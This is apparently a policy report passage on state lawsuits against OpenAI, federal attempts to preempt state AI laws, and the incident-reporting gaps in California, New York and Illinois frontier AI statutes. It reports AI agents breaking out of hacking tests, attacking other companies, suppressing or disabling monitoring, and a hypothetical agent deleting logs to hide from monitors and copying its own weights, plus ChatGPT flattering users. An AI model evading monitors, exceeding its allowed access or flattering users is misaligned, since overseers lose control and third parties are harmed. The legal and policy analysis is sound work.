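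The comparison with other laboratories might help OpenAI more on whether its precautions were reasonable. If it contained its tests as well as its competitors did, it can argue that it met the standard of the time, but courts do not have to accept this. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a well-known 1932 decision, a federal court held the owner of two tugboats liable for carrying no working radios, even though most of the industry had not adopted them either. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to take a sensible precaution.

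OpenAI could also argue that the attack is over and that it has fixed the weaknesses, so a court has nothing left to correct. To counter this, Bonta cites two later OpenAI publications, which Boone describes as part of the lawsuit. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

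Quoting a company's admissions in a complaint, as happened with OpenAI's reports, gives the company less reason to publish the next report, and a company that had disclosed nothing would have been harder to sue. Mandatory incident reports would reduce this problem because companies could no longer lawfully avoid attention by staying silent.

### Florida and eight other states

Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued first. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that he filed the case in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent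 misrepresentation and one of public nuisance.

The harms Florida Attorney General Uthmeier alleges come from a released product. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* mentions the suicide of a 16-year-old who had talked extensively with ChatGPT and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. Uthmeier had also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April.

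On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Seven have Republican attorneys general: Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eighth was Arizona (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for teenagers that many competitors lack, and that policy should apply to the entire industry.

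| | Florida | Eight states | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 1 June 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Defendants | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman | OpenAI | OpenAI's nonprofit and its main company |
| Main subject | Harm to ChatGPT users and others, and claims that it was safe | ChatGPT's agreeable design and its effects on users | Testing of unreleased models, and claims about its safety |
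| Main legal basis | Trade practices, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and nuisance | Consumer protection | Unfair competition and nuisance |
| Penalty per violation | Up to $10,000 | Depends on the state | $2,500 for each defendant |

The Florida and October cases could still affect how OpenAI builds its models. A chatbot's tendency to agree with people comes largely from its training, so a court that found the design defective might require more than a warning label or parental control. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, the state also accuses the company of putting speed to market above safety and disregarding experts' warnings. If the state proved this, a court might order more testing before release. Neither case would do much about a hacking test on a model the public has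 never used.

Florida and California will also need different evidence. Florida can point to people who died, but it has to show that ChatGPT, and not only the person using it, caused the deaths. OpenAI can't blame a user for the attack on Hugging Face, but California has to show that an attack on one company endangered the public.

Florida's case also differs in that Altman could face a personal penalty. That could influence an executive who might treat a fine on the company as a business expense, but Florida would have to tie the violations to his own decisions. Like California's case, Florida's is based mostly on information and belief. Florida Attorney General Uthmeier claims direct knowledge only of the defendants' public statements.

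### Lawsuits compared with statutes

A lawsuit can apply an old, general duty to conduct that no legislator foresaw. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care, and SB 53 dropped that duty. If Bonta wins on public nuisance, a court will have decided that OpenAI's testing was unreasonably dangerous and told the company what to change. OpenAI would then face a requirement close to the one SB 1047 would have imposed on all developers.

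In practice, states bring such cases after the damage is done. Nuisance law allows them to act earlier, but only if the attorney general knows about the danger. OpenAI lost control of agents dozens of times, and California sued only after the agents had attacked a company that noticed the attack. A reporting law that covered near misses could have alerted the state sooner.

Lawsuits are also slow. The lead paint case began in 2000 and settled in 2019, and the Johnson & Johnson case took six years from filing to the appeal ruling. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the October suits, but states had been suing it since 2023. OpenAI will replace its current models several times in three years, so a judgment about the tests of July 2026 might by then describe systems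 that nobody uses.

Bonta could ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. California courts make this somewhat easier for the government than for private parties. If a statute provides for injunctions and the state shows that it will probably win, the courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A judge might order better monitoring on that basis, but would probably hesitate to stop a company's research before a trial.

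The effort also depends on one official. Bonta chose the defendant and the legal theories, and he or a successor can settle on any terms that seem sufficient. A good settlement might require outside inspectors and prompt reports of every loss of control, but the state could also accept a poor one that includes only a payment and a promise. Even a victory at trial would not bind judges in other cases, because in California only published appellate decisions do that. Other developers might still improve their tests to avoid being sued.

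### The letter to Congress

The attorneys general have acknowledged that lawsuits are not enough. A group led by New York's Letitia James wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate in a letter dated 23 September 2026 and released the next day. They said they were working to hold frontier laboratories accountable under existing state laws, but that federal oversight was "urgently needed to prevent future disasters" (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*).

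Twenty-six attorneys general signed, representing 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026) gives the number of states as 23 but lists 24. It names New York separately and then 23 others, so it probably left New York out of the total. The Illinois Attorney General lists the same 26 signatories and summarises what they want in a federal law:

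- federal oversight of safety tests and standards, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks
- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings
- leaders who can make critical safety decisions without having to maximise profit
- international cooperation to pace AI progress and prevent harmful superintelligence
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules

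The demand for leaders free from the profit motive resembles a term that California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI in 2025. The demand for international cooperation goes well beyond any state law, since no state can negotiate the pace of AI development with China.

Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma was the only Republican in the group, which called itself bipartisan. Arizona, which has a Democratic attorney general, is the only state that both signed the letter and joined the October lawsuits. Republican attorneys general have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children, but almost none signed the request for federal rules on frontier models.

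Letting state attorneys general enforce a federal law on frontier AI would partly solve the problem of relying on one official. Congress has used this arrangement before, for example in the federal law on children's online privacy, which lets state attorneys general sue companies that violate it. Under a similar law for frontier AI, a developer that had reached an understanding with one attorney general could still face a lawsuit from another.

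## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Since May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and President Trump have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress has not passed any of their proposals, and an executive order that Trump signed in December 2025 has not displaced any state law. Governors and attorneys general from both parties opposed the attempts in Congress. If the first attempt had succeeded, California, New York and Illinois could not have enforced the frontier AI laws they later passed.

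### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main budget bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on states and cities enforcing most AI laws. The moratorium exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology, so the nuisance and unfair competition claims that California later brought against OpenAI would probably have survived.

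Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and so need votes from both parties. But everything in a budget bill must concern federal money. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which gives states $42 billion to extend high-speed internet.

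Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that the final drafts put BEAD money at risk only in states that accepted a share of an extra $500 million, so a state could have kept its AI laws by turning down the new money. The last version was also meant to exempt laws on children's safety online.

Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the House version in May. More than 260 state legislators also opposed it, and Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that the critics called it "reckless". In late June, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked congressional leaders to remove the clause. Their letter probably carried more weight than the Democrats' objections, because the bill needed only Republican votes and these governors supported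 the rest of it. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, favoured a federal override.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, because even Cruz voted to remove the clause once it was certain to fail. He had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she withdrew her support the day before the vote.

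### The defence bill

Later in July, the White House published an AI plan that proposed withholding broadband money from states with "burdensome" AI laws. In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders wanted to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures that might fail on their own.

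Trump endorsed the plan on social media, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" and that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race", Quinlan reports. Republican leaders had not yet released the wording, so it was unclear whether any federal safety rules would replace the state ones.

On 25 November, thirty-six attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the plan. Sanders and Florida's Ron DeSantis, both Republican governors, also objected publicly. In early December, Republican leaders left the ban out of the final defence bill.

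### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws until Congress passes a national standard. The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for that standard to be "minimally burdensome".

According to Bullock, a draft of the order that leaked in November criticised California's SB 53 by name and dismissed worries about catastrophic risk as "purely speculative suspicion". The signed order names only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock concluded that federal action against SB 53 had changed from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

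| Part of the order | Deadline | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January; the department has backed xAI in two lawsuits |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Apparently not published |
| Notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | 11 March 2026 | Apparently not issued |
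| Review of conditions on other federal grants | None | No general policy announced |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on state laws that alter AI output | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July |
| Proposal for a federal law | None | Four-page framework published in March |

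The proposal to Congress could not call for overriding state laws on child safety, data centres or states' own purchasing. As Bullock points out, those exemptions apply only to the proposal. The task force could still sue over a child safety law, and an agency could still try to withhold a grant because of one.

### The task force and the courts

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force in a memorandum on 9 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, she appointed senior officials to it, including representatives of the Solicitor General's office, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court.

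In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, which led to an agreed pause but no ruling on the law itself. Cooper and colleagues note that the order had listed burdens on interstate commerce as the first ground for suing a state, but the department did not mention them in its complaint. The department also did not mention the task force in its announcement.

The second case concerns a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images. The law allows penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law restricted free speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

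On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the Minnesota law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case, the main reasons were that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether the law violates the First Amendment, so the decision is little help in predicting how other AI laws would fare. xAI has appealed.

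Neither law deals with catastrophic risk, and the department does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws. Developers could bring such a case themselves if the laws were as costly as critics say. Bullock found no company that had sued over the most prominent state AI laws by the time Trump signed the order. xAI has since sued Colorado, but OpenAI and Anthropic have supported the Illinois frontier law, including its audits.

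### The list of laws and the broadband money

Trump told the Commerce Department to list, at a minimum, two categories of state law: those that make AI models change "truthful outputs", and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The first category was aimed at Colorado. The second could include SB 53 and its successors, which consist mostly of disclosure requirements.

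In February, Republican Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy tried to get New York onto the Commerce Department's list by writing to Secretary Howard Lutnick about the state's RAISE Act and Colorado's law (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026). But the department missed its deadline, and in June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. One reason for the delay may be that a published list would give states a specific decision to challenge in court.

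The broadband condition depends on the list. It would apply to "non-deployment" money, the BEAD funds that states do not need to build networks. About $20 billion of this was on hold in June, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Arielle Roth, who heads the agency that runs BEAD, told a House hearing on 30 June that she had made "no final decision" on tying the money to AI laws.

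Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, replied at the hearing that her state should not have to choose between its AI laws and rural internet access. California and Illinois were then the only states whose main BEAD plans still lacked approval. Roth denied that she was holding California to a different standard.

In September, NTIA decided to spend part of the leftover BEAD money on a new round of bids to build networks, and put off decisions about other uses (Neenan 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). At the end of the month, states were still waiting to hear how they could use the rest (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

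A dispute over broadband funding suggests how a governor might respond to a federal grant condition that limits state AI laws. The terms of California's $1.42 billion grant for building networks bar the state from enforcing its own internet regulations for 14 years, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state took the money in November but said it would stand behind its net neutrality laws, which require internet providers to treat all traffic equally. If California enforces those laws, the federal government may try to recover the grant, and a court would have to decide whether the terms were lawful.

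The threat of losing money may have influenced states even though no agency has carried it out. Bullock expected it to work best in Republican states with small budgets and large rural populations, because California and New York could afford to lose the money. Some later events fit this prediction. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and Pritzker signed the Illinois act the following July, while Utah's Republican legislature dropped its frontier bill under direct White House pressure. However, the White House memo to Utah did not mention grants, so political loyalty may explain that case better than money.

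States also continued to pass other AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 29 states enacted at least one in the first half of 2026. It suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing laws more than the number of laws passed.

### The FTC and the FCC

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that consumers expect an AI system to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards another goal may be deceiving them, even if it does so to obey a state law. On this theory, a state law that required such steering would conflict with federal law, which would override it.

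The statement's text weakens the theory. The FTC accepts that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by telling users truthfully what its model aims to do. If so, a company could obey both the state and federal laws, and they would not conflict. The FTC also hurt its argument by targeting Colorado's new law, which had already replaced the earlier one and contains no duty to prevent discrimination.

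EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate enough. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued that the FTC has no power to override state AI laws. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final policy statement. Such a statement would only explain how the agency reads the law, although companies could cite it in court.

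The FTC's theory poses little threat to frontier laws, since they do not regulate what a model should answer. The FCC's part of the order threatens them more directly, because a national disclosure standard could replace the safety frameworks and incident reports that states require. But the FCC regulates telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who supports overriding state AI laws but thinks the FCC is "highly unlikely" to succeed.

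### Why an order cannot displace a state law

The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but it does not mention presidential orders. An executive order is an instruction to officials who work for the president. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts reconsider a death sentence, even to carry out a treaty obligation. A federal agency's regulation can override state law, but only within the powers Congress gave the agency.

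Congress has broad power to override state AI laws, because companies sell AI across state lines. It has less freedom to impose a moratorium that blocks state rules without setting federal ones. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from legalising sports betting, because it gave orders to state legislatures instead of regulating people or companies. Supporters of a moratorium could answer that it would give developers a right to operate free of state rules, much as a 1978 law did for airlines. That argument might succeed, but a federal law that set duties for developers and replaced the corresponding state rules would be easier to defend in court.

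### When a state law burdens interstate commerce too much

The dormant Commerce Clause allows courts to strike down some state laws even when Congress has not acted. The clearest violation is a law that favours local businesses over out-of-state ones. The three frontier laws apply to developers wherever they are based, and California's falls most heavily on companies in California.

Critics mostly object that these laws control what happens in other states. The Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), letting stand a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Most of the farms were outside California, but the court refused to forbid state laws simply because they change how companies operate in other states.

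Critics have more hope under an older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The Supreme Court said there that a law that treats everyone equally is still invalid if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The case concerned an Arizona rule that would have forced a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state. Six of the nine justices in the pork case wanted to keep this test.

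The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has used the *Pike* test to argue that laws like the RAISE Act would bring few safety benefits. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgement, which courts usually leave to legislators, and that the Court in *Pike* distinguished safety laws from the law it struck down. The burden also looks modest, because the large developers were already writing safety frameworks before any state required them. Illinois's yearly audits will cost more, but to strike them down a judge would still have to find the cost clearly excessive compared with the benefit of preventing a disaster.

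### When required disclosure raises free-speech problems

The First Amendment limits a state's power to force a company to speak. Courts usually allow states to require statements of plain fact, such as the ingredients in food. They are more suspicious of laws that make a company give its opinion on a disputed subject.

Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are the most useful guide. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and treat hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk that their services will expose children to harmful material.

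SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts, such as the extent to which outside evaluators took part in an assessment, and judgements, including the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk. A challenger would compare the judgements with the reports in the *NetChoice* case. California could answer that a frontier developer is describing the physical dangers of its own product, as drug makers do, whereas the earlier laws made companies take positions on other people's speech. That is a good answer, but no appeals court appears to have ruled on it for a frontier AI law.

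This argument is probably the most serious constitutional threat to the state laws, because it does not depend on Congress or a federal agency and one ruling could endanger all three laws. A developer that has publicly supported such laws would find it awkward to sue, but the Justice Department or another company could still raise the argument.

### What conditions the government can attach to grants

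Congress can use money to persuade states to do what it could not order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. But Congress must state the condition clearly, the condition must relate to the grant's purpose, and the pressure cannot amount to compulsion. In 2012 the court found compulsion when Congress threatened to take away all existing Medicaid money from states that did not expand the programme.

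An agency also needs authority from Congress to add a funding condition. Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD money among states and, as Matsui told the House hearing, did not make the money depend on whether a state regulates AI. Trump claims in his order that differing state AI laws could undermine broadband projects. Bullock finds this "a hard argument to take seriously", since a rule about AI companies' safety documents would hardly affect anyone laying cable.

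An immigration case supports the states. After Trump told agencies to cut off funding to places that limit cooperation with immigration officers, the Transportation Department required all its grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. A federal court in Rhode Island ruled in November 2025 that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on spending conditions.

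States would find a BEAD case harder to win. Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the general law that lets courts overturn arbitrary agency action, and told courts to uphold those decisions unless they resulted from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might avoid that rule by arguing that the agency acted entirely outside its powers, but Bullock describes this exception as narrow. A state as rich as California would also have a weak claim of compulsion, because its share of the money is small compared with its budget.

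Federal officials may be able to deter state AI laws even if they would lose in court. A state that sues could wait years for its federal funding, and some legislatures would probably rather drop an AI bill than take that risk.

### Bills in Congress in 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI.

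Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would have imposed federal safety duties. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish frameworks covering catastrophic risk, which the draft defined with the same figures as SB 53. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could have cost a developer up to 30 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

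Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call found no difference in the text between federalising a law and preempting it. The bill would also have preempted California's law on publishing information about training data and part of its law on watermarks.

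Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current minimum set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". His objection became more persuasive when Newsom's administration called for much stricter state rules after the July break-in at Hugging Face. Its proposals concern how companies develop models, so the draft would probably have blocked most of them until 2029 or later.

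Some of the companies' critics liked parts of the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states.

By September, some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay the autumn recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Later that month, 26 attorneys general asked Congress for federal rules that left state laws in place.

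In December, Hashim and colleagues compared three bills: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. The change is clearest in Trahan's bill, because her June draft contained the three-year override. That draft drew protests from safety groups and an advertising campaign in her own state, and the summer's incidents made it harder to argue that states should stop legislating.

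None of the three bills had become law, and a later Congress could add an override of state laws during negotiations. Republican votes may be hard to win without one, because many Republicans and companies mainly want uniform rules from a federal law.

### The governors' principles

On 1 October 2026 Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat who chairs the National Governors Association, announced a bipartisan group of governors on AI. He said that without federal leadership, "the governors cannot just sit on our hands" (Sloan 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). Governors in Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia had taken action on AI in the previous month.

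The group published its principles on 22 November. Its leaders are Moore, Josh Stein of North Carolina, also a Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) says the principles should help states coordinate their rules and inform the incoming Congress. Stanciuc lists six:

- the federal government handles national and international risks from AI development, while states protect their residents and govern how people use AI
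- policies advance innovation and protect the public
- workers get help with disruption
- safeguards match credible, evidence-based risks, and governments review them regularly
- federal and state rules avoid duplication and conflict
- rules do not favour large companies or keep small ones out

The governors also want developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents. In a television interview, the four leaders urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

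The principles don't settle the hardest question, which is whether federal law should override state laws on frontier AI development such as SB 53. Their division of work resembles the one in the June draft, which would have overridden state laws on development and kept those on use. Members of Congress could therefore quote the first principle to support displacing SB 53, or the governors' warning about overrides to support keeping it. That ambiguity probably made it easier for governors of both parties to agree. It also suggests that many governors care more about keeping their power to set policy on chatbots, children and jobs than about regulating frontier models.

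### The case for one national rule

The most common argument for overriding state AI laws is the cost of complying with them. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and a company has to read each new law even if it turns out to require nothing new. Definitions, deadlines and forms can differ between states, which is hardest on small firms without a legal department. This is a good argument about laws on hiring software or chatbots, which cover many small companies. It is weaker for frontier AI laws because only three states have one, the texts are largely the same, and most duties fall on large developers.

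A better version of the argument concerns expertise. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and those who can are expensive to hire. New York announced its AI office's first full-time employee only in September 2026, and California and Illinois gave much of the work to emergency agencies. A single federal regulator could afford better staff and use classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that state officials normally cannot see. States can only partly make up for these disadvantages by sharing reports and recognising each other's auditors.

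Supporters of a national rule also cite competition with China. If American developers lead their Chinese competitors by only months, one state could erase that lead by delaying them, and no state law would slow Chinese developers outside the American market. This objection would be serious if a state stopped companies from training or releasing models, but none of the current frontier laws does so. They require documents, reports and, in Illinois, audits. These cost little compared with the billions that developers spend on computing power. California also requires developers to describe how they protect model weights from theft, which might make it harder for China to catch up by stealing them. The argument will be stronger if California adopts an emergency shutdown power or a cap on automated AI research.

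The third argument is about democracy. Developers rarely make a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for everyone. About one in nine Americans lives in California, and people in Texas or Ohio cannot vote out its legislators. National security and competition with other countries affect all Americans, and the Constitution gives those subjects mainly to the federal government. Pritzker and other governors have said they want state laws to build a national framework.

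States have long influenced each other's products in this way, as California did with its car emissions rules, and Congress can end the practice by passing a law. Residents of other states also get some protection from California's rules at no cost to their own governments. But the complaint is fair when a rule is costly and its benefits are uncertain, because the people who pay for it may have had no say in it.

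All three arguments support a federal law more strongly than they support banning state laws without replacing them. The 2025 moratorium would have given companies uniform rules by leaving frontier developers with no binding safety duties. NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, opposed both the moratorium and executive action against state laws, and said overriding the states would undermine public trust.

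The harder choice is whether federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed or a maximum. A minimum would leave states free to respond to new dangers, but companies would still face different rules in different states. A maximum would give companies certainty, but if it became outdated, states could not act until Congress updated it. The three-year limit in the June draft was meant to reduce that risk, though three years is a long time in AI development.

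Another compromise is the Illinois clause that lets developers follow a comparable federal standard instead of the state's own rules. If more states adopted such a clause, a strong federal law would give companies nearly uniform rules without overriding state laws. State duties would remain in force if the federal law were weak.

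## One developer under several state laws

From 1 January 2027, a company that trains frontier models will have to follow the laws of California, New York and Illinois at once. The three laws share most of their wording, which keeps compliance costs fairly low. They also share a gap, because a developer that loses control of an AI agent might not have to tell any of the three states, even if the agent then breaks into another company.

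### A break-in that injures nobody

Alder is a hypothetical developer with offices in California, $2 billion in annual revenue and customers in every state. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a software company calls to say that someone has broken into its servers. Alder's engineers trace the attack to their own test of how well an unreleased frontier model can hack. An agent running on the model had found a flaw in the test environment, reached the internet and copied the software company's files. Nobody was hurt, and the repairs will cost $5 million.

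Alder must report the break-in only if it is a "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California law, gives four definitions of the term. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the act published by the Illinois General Assembly use the same four definitions.

Two of them require death or bodily injury, and another requires catastrophic harm, such as over $1 billion in property damage. The copied files might count as property, which can be intangible, but a fall in the software company's share price would not count because all three laws exclude lost equity value. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and using a software flaw is not obviously deception.

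Alder therefore has nothing to report in any of the three states, and there is no penalty for staying silent. Small changes to the facts would alter the answer in ways that do not track the danger very well:

| What the agent does | Must Alder report it? |
|---|---|
| Leaves through a software flaw and copies files | No |
| Also deletes log entries so that Alder's monitors miss it | Possibly, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
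| Deletes the entries during a test designed to see whether it will deceive Alder | No |
| Copies its own model's weights to an outside server | No, unless someone is hurt as a result or it deceived Alder |
| Enters a hospital's network and could harm patients, but has not yet done so | No, unless it deceived Alder |
| Shuts down hospital equipment and injures a patient | Yes |

The hospital case exposes a drafting problem in all three laws. They require a developer to alert an authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But unless it involves deception, an event counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody has been hurt or the damage is enormous. Read literally, the emergency rule would not apply to an agent about to cause its first injury. A sensible company would call the hospital anyway, but these laws would not require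 it to.

The whistleblower chapter of California's SB 53 has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of model weights that causes only property damage. The definition in the reporting chapter leaves out the wording on property damage from such a theft.

Now suppose that Alder's engineers find deleted log entries at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 3 March and conclude that the agent was hiding from them in a way that meets the definition. Alder would then owe reports to four offices:

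- New York's DIGIT office, by 3 p.m. on Saturday 6 March
- the Illinois emergency management agency and the Illinois attorney general, by the same hour
- California's Office of Emergency Services, by Thursday 18 March

The reports could be nearly identical, because each state requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. If Alder sent none of them, each state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, for a total of up to $3 million, or 0.15% of Alder's annual revenue. If Alder also failed to report a later incident, the maximum for that incident would be $7 million, because New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million each for a repeat violation.

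Alder might also be able to argue that New York's law does not cover this model, because the law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Alder has not released the model and might have trained and tested it in Texas. If the software company's servers were in New York, the state could argue that the model had operated there. If they were in Ohio, New York's law might not apply to the incident. California's law has no such clause, but Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume that a California statute does not apply outside the state. Alder's offices in California would make that presumption easier to overcome.

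State officials could still learn of the original break-in in other ways. Anyone, including the software company, can file a report, but officials don't have to review reports from the public. Alder must also regularly send each state summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. If Alder made such an assessment after the break-in, and if a test counts as internal use, officials might read a summary up to three months later.

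Alder could also face a penalty for the break-in itself if its safety framework had promised to isolate such tests. That claim would be possible in California and New York in March 2027 but not in Illinois, where the duty to follow a framework starts in 2028.

The software company may have stricter disclosure duties than Alder. As KQED points out, California makes hacked companies disclose data breaches, but no comparable rule makes a developer disclose that its model did the hacking. If the files contained customers' personal data, the company might have to write to all of them while Alder could say nothing. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, an incident that nobody had disclosed and that SB 53 did not cover.

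New York may be able to close the gap fastest, because DIGIT could use its rule-making power to ask for reports of escapes that hurt nobody. The law expressly allows additional reporting that serves safety and transparency, so New York would have a good answer if a developer objected that an agency cannot widen the narrow definition legislators chose. California and Illinois would need new legislation.

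### The three laws compared

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They differ mainly in timing, audits and fines.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | The same thresholds, for models at least partly in New York; exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities | The same thresholds as California |
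| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Audits | None required | None required | Every year from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; DIGIT for registration | Attorney general; emergency agency for registration |
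| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| First annual summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

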